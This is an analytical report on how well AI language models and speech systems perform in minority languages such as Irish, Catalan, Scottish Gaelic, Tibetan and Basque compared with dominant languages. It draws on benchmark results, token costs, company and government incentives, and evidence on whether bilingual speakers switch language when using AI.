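| Model | English | Irish | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 55.8% | 20.4 | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3% | 58.4% | 12.9 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 46.5% | 17.9 | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 63.0% | 39.7% | 23.3 | 37% |
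| Aya Vision 32B | 48.4% | 2.3% | 46.1 | 95% |
| Aya Vision 8B | 38.6% | 0.4% | 38.2 | 99% |
| Average | 60.3% | 33.8% | 26.4 | 44% |

The average gap of 44% is a poor guide to what a pupil would have experienced, because much of it comes from the two Aya models, which could hardly answer in Irish at all. A pupil who used GPT-4.1 for both languages would have lost 18% by asking in Irish. One who used the best model for each language, o4-mini for English and GPT-4.1 for Irish, would have lost 23%.

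Some models also replied in the wrong language. Of the four stronger models, only GPT-4.1 answered Irish questions in Irish at least 80% of the time, even though Tran and colleagues counted an answer as Irish unless more than half of its sentences were English. The confidence reported by every model was above 80%, so it didn't help users spot wrong answers.

Using a machine judge is a possible weakness. *Qomhrá* (2025), a paper on building an Irish–English model, found that Irish speakers ranked the leading models differently than machine judges did. But they were ranking how well the models wrote Irish, and a judge that only checks a chemistry answer against a marking scheme has less room for error.

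Parallel tests also miss some of what speakers want from a model. They leave out idioms that exist in only one of the two languages, and translated tests seldom include questions about local history. Tests written by and for speakers cover both, but they usually have no exact counterpart in the dominant language, so they measure how good a model is but not how large the gap is. For example, Accent Obert planned to give the main chatbots Catalonia's university entrance exams and its official Catalan tests up to the highest level, according to Ara's *The AI will undergo a selection process* (2026). The results could be used to compare a chatbot with students, but not with its own performance in Spanish.

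### Catalan, Danish and Spanish

Accent Obert's benchmark compares 40 widely used AI systems in Catalan, English, Spanish and Danish on six types of task. The average gap between Catalan and English is 27%. The gap for Danish is half that, at 13 to 14%, although Danish has about six million speakers and Catalan has ten million. Abellà attributes the difference to the Danish state's investment and bargaining power.

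The average again combines very different systems. The best models, which come from three or four companies, score between 70% and 75% in Catalan. Meta's Llama scores 51% and Microsoft's small Phi 4 only 38%, about half its English score. Abellà does not give the best models' English scores. If they were around 90%, the relative gap would be 17 to 22%. Even if they were perfect, it would be only 25 to 30%.

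He does not give the Spanish scores either, though the gap with Spanish matters more for language shift in Catalonia. One way to estimate it is to combine his figures with *Leaderboard ODESIA*, on which UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, compares models in Spanish and English. *Leaderboard ODESIA* puts Spanish 18% to 20% behind English, but this figure depends heavily on an adjustment. On ten tasks with unpublished test data, the best Spanish results averaged 0.61 and the best English ones 0.60, so the raw scores show no gap. UNED then ran simple algorithms with no knowledge of either language on both versions of each task. Where such an algorithm does better on the Spanish version, that version is easier, so an equal score in Spanish shows less ability. After UNED adjusted for these differences in difficulty, English was 17% ahead on the ten tasks. The gap on single tasks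 ranged from 71%, for finding mentions of disabilities, to −19%, for question answering, where Spanish did better.

If English is set at 100, Catalan scores 73 on Accent Obert's test. Assuming that Spanish does at least as well as Danish, at about 86, and no better than English on the same tasks, Catalan is between 16% and 27% behind Spanish on average, and probably less in the best models. The 18% gap on the ODESIA leaderboard would instead put Spanish at 82 and Catalan 11% behind it. That estimate is less safe because it puts Spanish behind Danish, although models have far more Spanish text to learn from. The ODESIA models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, which may explain the mismatch.

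On simpler tasks, models do not always perform best in English. *Multilingual large language models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) reports that models consistently did better on a comprehension test in several Romance languages, including some with less training data, than in English. Models did worse than people in every language tested.

*IberoBench* (Baucells, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison of Catalan with Spanish. It tests 33 models on 62 tasks in Basque, Catalan, Galician, Spanish and Portuguese. These are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, so the results are a better guide for developers than for chatbot users.

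A model's general ability can matter more for routine work in Catalan than how much Catalan it was trained on. *LLM performance on mathematical reasoning in Catalan language* tested models on problems from the Kangaroo competition for schools, each with five possible answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, solved up to 96% of them. Spain's publicly funded ALIA, trained on Spanish and Catalan, scored below every other model in the study and below random guessing.

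Models that cost little can still be good at Catalan. In July 2026, the software association Softcatalà compared 19 models in Catalan and recommended a free one that people can run on a home computer (Noguera Martínez, *Ni GPT ni Claude*, 2026). In November it opened ArenaCat, a site where speakers judge models' Catalan without knowing which model wrote it (VIA Empresa, *Softcatalà llança GarbellaVeus i ArenaCat*, 2026). These judgements may catch problems that accuracy scores miss, such as Spanish constructions in an otherwise correct answer.

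### Scottish Gaelic and Irish

Scottish Gaelic has much less text online than Catalan, and OpenAI does not list it among ChatGPT's supported languages. This makes it a harder test of whether models can learn a small language from whatever text is online. *GaelEval* (Devine, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on grammar, Gaelic culture and translation.

For the grammar test, an expert wrote 120 sentences, each with a gap and four possible answers. In one, about Màiri seeing "the blood", the model has to choose the right form of the article and noun. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.3% right, more than the average of 78.1% among 30 fluent speakers. GPT-5 scored 69.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.2%. The best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored 45%. Guessing would score 25% on average.

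Models do well on textbook grammar, and so do people who learned Gaelic from textbooks. The twelve participants who had spoken Gaelic since early childhood averaged 70.9%, while the seven advanced speakers, most of whom had learned it as adults, averaged 82.6%. Gemini 3 Pro was much better than people at relative clauses, but it got only half of the items on questions and tags right, compared with 85% for fluent speakers. On set phrases, the speakers scored 82% and the leading models 40% to 60%. There were only ten items of each kind, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that a model may write a correct Gaelic report and still sound odd in a chat, the use that would matter most to someone practising the spoken language.

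Each of the 1,087 questions about culture exists in both Gaelic and English, so the scores can be compared directly. The average model answered 63.8% correctly in Gaelic and 73.3% in English. Gemini 3 Flash did almost equally well in both, with 91.4% in Gaelic and 91.6% in English, while GPT-4o Mini, a cheap model from 2024, got 43% and 65%. So a Gaelic speaker might have a strong reason to switch to English with GPT-4o Mini but none with Gemini 3 Flash.

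These questions are easier than the Irish exams. GPT-5.2 wrote them from transcripts of a podcast for Gaelic learners, and they are multiple choice, so models do not have to write any Gaelic. Some models may also have trained on the transcripts, which are online in both languages.

Translation requires the model to write. Devine and colleagues scored it with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. GPT-5 scored 70 when translating into English and 57 into Gaelic, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 70 and 49. This gap is the generation bottleneck that Meta's researchers found across many languages. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no gap, scoring about 72 into English and 71 into Gaelic. BLEU gives no credit for the right word with the wrong ending, so it tends to penalize Gaelic more than English.

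These results make one of Accent Obert's findings puzzling. Abellà writes that models lose more than forty points when they translate into Catalan, compared with English. GPT-5 loses only 13 points in Gaelic, even though models have far less text in that language. Abellà does not say how the benchmark scores translations, and weak models may account for much of the loss. Until the scoring is clear, the figure is poor evidence that users of the best models get bad Catalan translations.

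Models did a little worse in Irish than in Gaelic when researchers last compared them with people. In *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), a test with 1,020 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, fluent speakers chose the correct one about 90% of the time. Every model did worse, though only three people took part. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, points out that such tests use the official standard, and models would probably do worse on the dialects of Kerry, Connemara or Ulster, which people in the remaining Irish-speaking areas use at home.

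### Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian

China's minority languages are further behind. *MiLiC-Eval* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) covers Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian, with nine parallel tasks and 24,000 items. It found open models especially weak on tasks that depend on sentence structure. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used part of that material in a broader test of 14 models on 17 tasks. The basic tasks include translation, reading and school maths, and the knowledge tasks include questions about local history, folklore and traditional medicine. Scores in the table are out of 100.

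| Model | Tibetan, basic | Tibetan, knowledge | Uyghur, basic | Uyghur, knowledge | Mongolian, basic | Mongolian, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3 | 52.5 | 65.5 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0 | 36.4 | 67.4 | 58.2 | 30.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 51.6 | 38.4 | 55.1 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 28.3 | 15.5 |
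| Average of 14 models | 44.2 | 32.1 | 46.9 | 39.1 | 31.7 | 19.9 |

Gemini's lead on the knowledge tasks may be inflated, because Li and colleagues used a Gemini model to write many of the questions and used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mark the open-ended answers. But the models' marks agreed fairly well with those of human experts, and Gemini also came first on the basic tasks, which don't need a model to mark them.

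Models do worst in Mongolian, although it is the main language of an independent state. China's Mongols write it in the traditional vertical script, while Mongolia mostly uses Cyrillic, so models can learn less from Mongolia's newspapers and websites than the shared language would suggest. GPT-5.1 almost matches Gemini on basic tasks in Uyghur but scores less than half as much in Mongolian.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a Tibetan speaker in Lhasa is more likely to use a Chinese model. Of the Chinese models tested, Qwen3-Max did best on basic Tibetan, but it scored 20 points below Gemini. The people for whom Mandarin is the obvious alternative therefore get worse service in Tibetan than one would expect from the top score.

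On average, the models scored 11 to 14 points lower on questions about minority cultures than on knowledge questions translated from Chinese tests. Li and colleagues conclude that translated tests make models look better at minority languages than they are. That warning is fair, but a low score on Tibetan medicine may reflect ignorance of the topic rather than weakness in Tibetan. If a model knows as little about the topic in Mandarin, a Tibetan speaker gains nothing by switching. The Gaelic test can separate the two causes because models answer each question twice. Li and colleagues give no Mandarin scores, so their results show that models are often poor in these languages, but not how much better a user would do in Mandarin.

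### Speech

Voice is further behind than text, even in Europe. Abellà reports that all twelve leading chatbots can hold a written conversation in Catalan, but only three can hold a spoken one.

*BlasBench* (Raj and Conway, 2026) tested twelve speech recognition systems on two public sets of Irish recordings. In Common Voice, volunteers read sentences aloud. FLEURS, the collection whose Māori part Te Hiku Media rejected, contains professional recordings of native speakers reading. Raj and Conway also wrote a program that tidies up the transcripts before scoring but keeps the accent marks, which can change a word's meaning in Irish (*fear* means "man" and *féar* means "grass").

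Microsoft's commercial service had a word error rate of 22.2% on Common Voice and 57.5% on FLEURS, where it left out about a third of the words. The largest version of Meta's Omnilingual ASR did worse on Common Voice (30.6%) but better on FLEURS (39.1%). Good English systems get only a few words in a hundred wrong when people read aloud. Systems tuned on Common Voice did much worse on FLEURS, so a good score on one set of recordings does not mean that a system will transcribe new speakers well.

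OpenAI's Whisper, which does not list Irish among its languages, had error rates above 100% on Irish speech, because extra words also count as errors. If someone says ten Irish words and the system writes fifteen unrelated English ones, ten are wrong and five are extra, so the error rate is 150%. Whisper often produced fluent English that had nothing to do with the recording. Newer versions were worse. On Common Voice, the error rate rose from 106% for the second large version to 126% for the third, and to 226% for a faster variant of the third.

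The best Irish results come from ABAIR, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that has worked on the language for years. It reports an error rate of 10.9% on its own private recordings and 19.6% on Common Voice. Raj and Conway attribute most of the remaining difference between systems to the amount of transcribed Irish speech rather than system design. Both public collections contain only recordings of people reading aloud, and there is no public test of Irish conversation, so errors are probably more frequent in everyday use.

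### What a paragraph costs

A model can give equally good answers in two languages and still cost more in one of them. Suppose a town hall sends the same paragraph of 1,200 characters to a model in Spanish and in Basque, and that the two versions are equally long. At the rates from the HPLT collection, 4.1 characters per token for Spanish and 3.0 for Basque, the number of tokens is:

Spanish: 1,200 / 4.1 ≈ 293 tokens

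Basque: 1,200 / 3.0 = 400 tokens

The Basque paragraph takes 37% more tokens than the Spanish one. If the developer charges $10 for a million tokens, the Spanish version costs 0.29 cents and the Basque one 0.40 cents. That difference is too small to make anyone give up Basque, and most people who use a chatbot pay a fixed subscription or nothing. But a million such paragraphs would cost about $4,000 in Basque and $2,900 in Spanish.

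Length limits affect ordinary users more. A model that can take in 100,000 tokens at once can read about 410,000 characters of Spanish but only 300,000 of Basque, so a long report may fit in Spanish but not in Basque. A service that caps daily use by tokens would also cut off a Basque user sooner. Basque replies take longer to appear because the model produces them one token at a time.

Text in other scripts can take many more tokens. When a tokenizer has no piece for a letter, it may split the letter into bytes, the units in which computers store text. A Tibetan letter takes up three bytes, so in the worst case 1,200 Tibetan letters would become 3,600 tokens. Most tokenizers have some Tibetan pieces, so the real number is usually lower, by an amount that depends on the model.

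### Whether the gap is closing

Scores from different tests are weak evidence of progress, because one test may be harder than another. For example, *TLUE* (2025) found that most models did worse than random guessing on a Tibetan test translated from Chinese, and Gemini 3 Flash later got 71.5 on basic Tibetan tasks. Models have probably improved, but the two tests use different questions and scoring. Comparing successive models on the same test gives better evidence, and the Gaelic results allow this. The table lists models from two companies, oldest first within each.

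| Model | Grammar | Culture, in Gaelic | Culture, in English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 63.9% | 73.4% | 9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.5% | 66.2% | 74.7% | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 85.3% | 88.5% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 66.7% | 70.7% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 79.9% | 83.4% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 0.3 |

The gap between English and Gaelic scores on the culture questions fell by two-thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and almost disappeared from the older Gemini model to the newer one. English scores also rose, so the gap narrowed because Gaelic scores rose faster. GPT-5.2 then did much worse than GPT-5. Its scores fell about as much in English as in Gaelic, which suggests the cause was not specific to Gaelic. Devine and colleagues left all models on their default settings, and GPT-5.2 may have reasoned less before answering.

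Models have made similar progress in Irish, with similar setbacks. In June, Údarás na Gaeltachta (2026), the state agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking areas, launched a public ranking of models. University College Cork, which helped develop the ranking, says it draws on five Irish tests, including IRLBench. At the launch, the agency described models as comparable to people on Irish tasks, but warned that Claude 3.7 had done worse than Claude 3.5 on many of them. A small Gemini model came first, ahead of much larger ones. The agency suspects that enlarging a model to improve its English may harm its Irish.

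Four weeks later, Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reported that all four new models had entered the top five. GPT-5 dropped from second place to sixth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 beat all earlier Claude models, and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, became the best open model and overtook several widely used commercial ones. The announcement gives ranks without scores, so it shows that models are improving in Irish but not whether the gap with their performance in English is closing.

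The Latxa models, trained specially for Basque, were once the only open models that could use the language decently. In a 2026 ranking, *zein hizkuntza eredu da hobea euskaraz*, xezpeleta notes that general open models such as Qwen and Gemma are now improving noticeably in Basque too.

In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2026) asked six models to form new words in Catalan, Spanish, English and Greek. A language's number of speakers predicted the results better than the complexity of its grammar, so grammar does not seem to be what makes small languages hard for models. A model can still do well in a language with few speakers and many word forms, as Gemini does in Gaelic.

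Progress in one language also doesn't guarantee progress in another. tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?* describes M-GATE, which tests 70 models in 30 languages. GPT-5.5 was the best translator overall but scored below the 50% expected from guessing at judging whether Fijian sentences were grammatical. Meta's Muse Spark scored 23%. Grok 4.20 came first on the Fijian test, but a Fijian speaker could not have predicted that from the other rankings.

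A gap can also close on one test because the test has become too easy. By early 2025, the best models were scoring close to 90% on older Irish tests of reading and topic recognition, but none reached 60% on the Leaving Certificate questions in Irish. Newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic probably do better. But none of the tests above covers the long tasks that people now give AI agents, such as researching and writing a report, where small language errors could add up.

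For many languages, nobody knows how large the gap is or whether it is closing. Even for Danish, *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) reported that models' abilities had until recently been hard to check because suitable tests were lacking. Zhuang appears on Chinese banknotes beside Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian, but Li and colleagues left it out of their test because good data was hard to find and two of the largest recent text collections contained no Zhuang.

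## Whether firms and national AI programmes will close the gap

The best commercial models have become good at Scottish Gaelic, although hardly anyone would buy a chatbot for its Gaelic. They are trained on most of the web, so they learn some of every language written there. Testing a model in a minority language, adding a voice mode and making its answers sound natural cost extra, and the company has to earn that money back. Bilingual speakers bring in little extra revenue because they are often already customers in the dominant language.

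### Why bilingual users bring in little extra revenue

Most of the cost of supporting a language is fixed. A company has to collect text, pay speakers to write and rate answers, and test each new model, which costs about the same for one million speakers as for ten million. The return comes only from people who would not otherwise have used the product:

extra profit = N × (u₁ − u₀) × r − F

N is the number of speakers, u₀ the share who use the product without support for their language, u₁ the share who use it with support, r the yearly revenue per user and F the yearly fixed cost. The numbers in this example are invented:

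| | Language A, nearly all bilingual | Language B, few bilinguals |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 10 million | 2 million |
| Use the chatbot without support | 40% | 5% |
| Use it with support | 41% | 35% |
| Extra users | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Extra revenue at $20 per user | $2 million | $12 million |
| Profit after a fixed cost of $5 million | −$3 million | $7 million |

Language A has five times as many speakers, but supporting it loses money. Speakers who get a clumsy answer in A and ask again in the dominant language are still customers, so the company loses nothing when they switch. The switch harms the language instead, and economists call this an externality because the harm falls on someone other than the party that causes it.

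Competition can change the result. Suppose a rival chatbot already works well in A, and 5% of the company's four million A-speaking users would switch to it. Supporting A would then keep those 200,000 users and attract 100,000 new ones, which together would be worth $6 million, more than the fixed cost. But supporting a language with 800,000 speakers who behaved the same way would bring in only $480,000.

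Training on extra languages can also make a model slightly worse in its main ones. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, cites research in which moderate amounts of multilingual text improved results in small languages but consistently worsened them in large ones. The loss is smaller in larger models, which may be one reason why the leading companies can include so many languages.

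Catalan websites fit the argument about bilingual customers. Accent Obert cites a January 2026 count, the WICCAC barometer, in which 67% of 3,572 websites aimed at people in the Catalan-speaking territories had a Catalan version. All the university and theatre sites did, but only 14% of household-appliance sites and 9% of car sites. Translating a website into Catalan is cheap, so car makers that don't do it probably expect to sell just as many cars without it.

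The Spanish car market suggests that competition might lead firms to support minority languages. None of the ten best-selling cars in Spain in 2025 had Catalan on its screen, but four of the ten best-selling electric cars did, including the top two. The makers of those four include Tesla and BYD, newcomers that still have to win customers from established brands. Ten models are too few to prove that competition is the reason, and newer software may be easier to translate.

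### How companies read demand

A company can decline to support a language that its model can already write. In June 2025, people who wrote in Catalan to Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, got a correct answer in Catalan. A fraction of a second later, the app replaced it with a message saying that the assistant did not know Catalan yet. The same happened in Basque, Galician and Greek, according to Cuesta, while some users managed to chat in Asturian and Aragonese. Meta told Accent Obert that it supported only thirteen languages, the smallest being Thai, with 70 million speakers.

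Accent Obert found that the assistant also refused requests in Catalan in Romania, Poland and the Netherlands but answered them in the United States. Cuesta infers that the model had learned Catalan, that Meta did not think its Catalan was good enough to support officially, and that European regulation probably explains the regional difference. If so, the obstacle was the burden of taking responsibility for the answers, which better training alone does not remove.

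Other companies have a much lower threshold for adding a language. In November 2025, Google announced that it was adding about 30 languages to Gemini, including Catalan, Galician and Basque, which has fewer than a million speakers. By February 2026, four of the twelve leading chatbots listed Catalan as a supported language. Extra revenue from Basque speakers is unlikely to explain Google's decision to add Basque, which suggests that adding a language has become much cheaper or that companies watch what their rivals offer.

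Accent Obert worries about a different signal, device settings. It estimates that one in five devices in Spain's Catalan-speaking territories is set to Catalan, whereas about one person in three in Catalonia mainly uses the language. The real difference could be larger or smaller, because the two figures cover different areas and the first is an estimate derived from official statistics. But phones often arrive set to Spanish, and many people never change the setting.

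The foundation's remedy is a campaign to get people, companies and town halls to change their settings. Besides the 20 to 25 million devices in homes, it counts 6 to 8 million in companies and institutions. Taking the middle of both ranges, and assuming that one in five is right for each group, the effect of switching every work device to Catalan would be:

now: 0.2 × (22.5 + 7) / 29.5 = 20%

after: (0.2 × 22.5 + 7) / 29.5 ≈ 39%

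The share would nearly double even if nobody changed the language on their phone at home. This is an upper limit, since many employers would refuse. The share is also a weak signal, because it could double without people speaking any more Catalan.

Chatbot companies can measure demand more directly, by the language of the messages they receive. This measure is also biased, because a Catalan speaker who switches to Spanish after poor answers in Catalan looks like a satisfied Spanish user. Cuesta reports that some chatbots used to change language without being asked, and that many users then stopped writing in Catalan, although continuing would have shown demand for it.

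### Why models are better at Danish than at Catalan

Danish is a good test of the economic argument because most Danes speak English well, so a company could serve them in English and lose few customers. Yet in Accent Obert's benchmark, Danish trails English by only half as much as Catalan does. Abellà credits the Danish state, which he says has spent years building collections of Danish text, negotiated with technology companies and paid for its researchers to join multilingual data projects. He does not say how much the state spent or identify any agreement it reached with a company.

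Denmark's spending on language models is modest and recent. The University of Copenhagen's *Ministry of Digital Affairs grants a total of 30.7 Million* describes a grant of DKK 30.7 million (about €4.1 million) to Danish Foundation Models, a project run by three universities and a research institute. The University of Southern Denmark explains that DKK 20.7 million of it covers 2024 to 2027 and the rest is for research. The government's AI strategy set aside another DKK 21 million to make text available for training, according to Elektronikfokus. The two sums come to a little over €1 per Danish speaker.

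Spain's digital ministry planned to put €5 million into AI in Basque, alongside €5.5 million from the Basque government (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). Together, that is more than €10 per speaker.

The timing does not fit either. In June 2026, months after Accent Obert had found commercial models ahead in Danish, the University of Southern Denmark (2026) still described Danish Foundation Models as ready to move from development to broader use. *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models* (Lundgreen, 2026) presents Mimir, a small Danish model that this work produced later that summer. *For et år siden afsatte regeringen 80 millioner kroner til digital suverænitet* (Computerworld, 2026) reports that after a year, apparently none of a DKK 80 million fund for reducing dependence on big technology companies had been spent.

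Public purchasing is a more plausible cause, but the evidence is thin. Computerworld's *Hvis amerikanerne lukker for adgang til kunstig intelligens, har staten en nødplan* (2026) describes StatGPT, a platform that gives Danish state employees access to American models without making the state depend on them. A customer of that size can insist on good Danish, while a company selling to the Spanish state can get by with Spanish. This is a reason to expect better Danish, but it doesn't prove that purchases produced it.

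Bargaining has worked at least once. Cuesta describes how a delegation that included Iceland's president visited OpenAI, which then worked with the country on GPT-4. Forty volunteers gave the model prompts, chose the best of four answers and corrected it, and about a hundred examples were enough to make a difference. Catalonia's AINA programme also works with OpenAI, so such a deal does not require a state. Danish and Greek are national languages, but both fell below Meta's threshold of 70 million speakers, so having a state does not guarantee support.

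The amount of text on the web explains more. According to Vaughan, Danish's share of crawled pages was two and a half times Catalan's. Abellà puts Catalan's share of online text at 0.47%, which would make it about equal to Danish's and rule out this explanation, but Common Crawl counted 0.17%. The pattern holds for other pairs, such as Slovenian and Galician. Each has somewhat over two million speakers, but Slovenian, the language of a state, has 0.126% of pages and Galician 0.028%.

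A state can produce this difference without any policy on AI. A furniture shop in Aarhus needs a Danish website because its customers expect one, whereas a shop in Girona can manage with only a Spanish one, as most car makers do. On this account, businesses already had less reason to publish in a language whose speakers also used another, and models were trained on the resulting web. Danes know English well but seldom use it with each other, so it does not play the same part in Denmark as Spanish does in Catalonia.

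The amount of text a developer can collect is not fixed, though. Salamandra's developers collected 19.6 billion words of Catalan, which they used twice in training, and 7.8 billion of Danish. This ratio is almost exactly the reverse of the one in the web crawl. *MrBERT* (2026), a paper on a model for analysing text, also lists about twice as much Catalan as Danish. The figures show that a developer who wants Catalan can find plenty, but not that more Catalan than Danish exists, because the Salamandra team looked much harder for Catalan. If Salamandra still turned out to be better at Danish, the amount of text would be a poor explanation for the Danish lead.

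Two other explanations are possible. Danes are richer than Catalans on average and may pay more for subscriptions, which would raise r in the formula. Models can also transfer what they learn between written Danish and Bokmål, the main Norwegian standard, because the two are very close. But transfer should help Catalan at least as much, because its relatives Spanish, French and Italian have far more text.

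### Which languages public programmes serve

Governments often present a national model as protection against English. Within the country, the effect depends on whether the model also covers minority languages.

| Programme | Languages it is meant for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ALIA (Spain) | Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician, Occitan and other European languages | Assistant released December 2025 |
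| AINA (Catalonia) | Catalan | Running since 2020 |
| Latxa (Basque Country) | Basque | Open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Many languages, including Romansh | Open model released 2025 |
| National Library models (Norway) | Bokmål and Nynorsk | Released by August 2026 |
| Danish Foundation Models (Denmark) | Danish | Moving into wider use in 2026 |
| BgGPT (Bulgaria) | Bulgarian | Released 2024 |
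| Bhashini (India) | Began with the 22 languages listed in the constitution | Government translation and speech platform, launched 2022 |
| Sahabat-AI (Indonesia) | Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese | Launched by two companies in 2024 |

Spain's programme does the most for minority languages. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025) describes it as entirely publicly funded, and El Periódico de Ceuta puts the initial investment at €10.1 million. The training text contains 9.5 words of Spanish for each word of Catalan and 75 for each word of Basque. On the web, the ratios are 32 and 320 to one, measured in characters. The developers also trained the tokenizer on about the same amount of text in every language, so that it would not break Basque paragraphs into many more pieces than necessary. As a side effect, Galician was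 put at a disadvantage because the developers had cut back the text in Portuguese, a close relative.

In December 2025, Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública added a translation model to ALIA that handles all of the country's official and co-official languages (*El Gobierno da un nuevo impulso a ALIA*, 2025). *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (2025) also lists Asturian and Aragonese, which are neither official nor co-official. Coverage is still very uneven. Occitan, which is official in Catalonia, has only 69 million words in the training text, compared with 39 billion for Catalan, counting repeated text.

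Funding is also uneven. Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos "para seguir apoiando unha intelixencia artificial* (2026) reports that the Galician part of ALIA had received €3.4 million from the Spanish government, which promised more and asked Galicia's government to contribute. For Basque, the Basque government offered slightly more than the Spanish government did. A language with a regional government willing to contribute therefore gets more than one without, regardless of how many people speak it.

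Good coverage has not made ALIA the best choice for a Catalan speaker. It did worse than guessing on the Catalan maths problems. In September 2026, Softcatalà's *Models d'intel·ligència artificial en català per a usar en local* recommended Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3 for a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. ALIA's assistant had been out for nine months by then, but at 40 billion parameters it is also too big for such a computer.

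The lasting value of these programmes may be their data. Villegas (2023), in *El projecte AINA, la IA i les tecnologies del llenguatge*, writes that one of AINA's aims is to make Catalan profitable and attractive for companies to include, and argues that technology changes quickly whereas data last. AINA therefore publishes its text, recordings and models under licences that are as permissive as possible. This lowers F, the fixed cost in the formula above. If F fell from $5 million to $1 million in the example, supporting language A would be profitable even without a rival. Te Hiku Media would object that large companies then profit from the speakers' work and owe them nothing. Catalonia accepts this because it wants Catalan in the products people already use.

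AI programmes that support only the national language can leave minorities relatively worse off. *Multilingualism and AI* (Tsvetkova and Stoicheva) discusses BgGPT as a tool for a comparatively small European language. Within Bulgaria, however, 8.7% of people speak Turkish and 3.9% speak Romani. Turkish speakers can use models trained on the large amount of web text from Turkey. Romani speakers have no state to supply text, so the better BgGPT becomes at Bulgarian, the more reason they have to use Bulgarian with it.

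Norway's national programme includes Nynorsk, the less used of the country's two written standards. *Norge betaler for språkmodeller trent på aviser* (Urke, 2026) reports that the country pays to train models on copyrighted newspaper text, and that the first free Norwegian-built models in both standards have been released. The developers of the language model Salamandra had found only 51 million words of Nynorsk, compared with 7.9 billion of other Norwegian. Newspapers contain a kind of Nynorsk that a company collecting free web pages would miss.

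### What companies will leave to governments

Companies will probably keep improving written chat in Catalan, Basque, Galician and Irish without being paid to. These languages have enough text for models to learn them as a by-product, and competitors now offer them too. A local company can also hope to profit from a language such as Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers, and two Indonesian companies have tried.

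Companies are much less likely to pay for voice, dialects and regular testing by native speakers where nearly everyone is bilingual, because customers can use the majority language, such as Spanish, instead. Yet these would matter most for using a minority language at home. Spain and the Basque Country have started to fund this work. An agreement in the BOE (2025), Spain's official gazette, includes plans for phones, tablets, watches and digital assistants that can interact with people in Basque.

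Languages with very little text need public money even for basic tools. Aranese, the Occitan of a single Pyrenean valley, has a few thousand speakers, too few for any plausible revenue per user to justify building its new language tools. They came from Linguatec IA, a cross-border project of universities, language bodies and the government of Aragon. The project presented its Aranese results in November 2026.

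Lack of money is not always the obstacle. Catalonia's government proposed €126 million for language policy in 2026, according to Diari Catalunya's *Record budget for Catalan*. That is about thirty times the grant to Danish Foundation Models, though most of the Catalan money is not for AI. A car maker can translate its website without a subsidy. Where support is already cheap but a company sees no gain in providing it, a legal duty or a condition in a public contract is likely to achieve more than another corpus.

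Greenland, a country of fewer than 60,000 people, shows how a legal duty can create a market for translation tools. Its main news publisher, Sermitsiaq, must by law publish in both Danish and Greenlandic, so it had over ten years of professional translations and a steady need for more. In 2023 a Danish start-up, MediaCatch, used that archive to build a translation tool. Cuesta reports that the tool was 80% accurate, compared with 20% for ChatGPT. It cut the time to translate a news story from hours to minutes, and Sermitsiaq began selling access to it with subscriptions.

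## Whether speakers change language when AI works better in another

A model that works less well in Basque than in Spanish speeds up language shift only if Basque speakers respond by using Spanish. Surveys and chat logs from 2024 to 2026 show that many bilingual people use a more widely spoken language with AI than with their family and friends, and some say they do so because the answers are better. But no published experiment appears to have made a chatbot better or worse in a minority language and then recorded which language bilingual people chose. So nobody knows how many would return to Basque if the answers in Basque became as good as those in Spanish.

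Accent Obert is building a set of more than 20 indicators for Catalan, covering eight areas of technology, because systematic measures are lacking. Most of the direct evidence is about people choosing between English and a national language, so it applies only indirectly to the choice between Basque and Spanish.

### The language people use with AI

The contrast between home and AI is clearest in Aruba and Curaçao. Of the 42 students in *Beyond Bilingual*, 74% said they mainly used Papiamentu/o with family and 83% with friends. At university, 60% mainly used Dutch. With AI, 67% mostly used English, which did not come first in any other part of their lives, so they were not simply using the language they studied in. The researchers suggest that the students expected better answers in English, but did not ask them whether this was the reason.

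*RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, also surveyed its 784 participants about which language they use with AI systems. Most people whose main language was Hindi reported using English, while Spanish speakers reported using Spanish. Better answers in English may be part of the reason. But many educated Indians study and work in English, and they might use it with a chatbot even if its Hindi were perfect.

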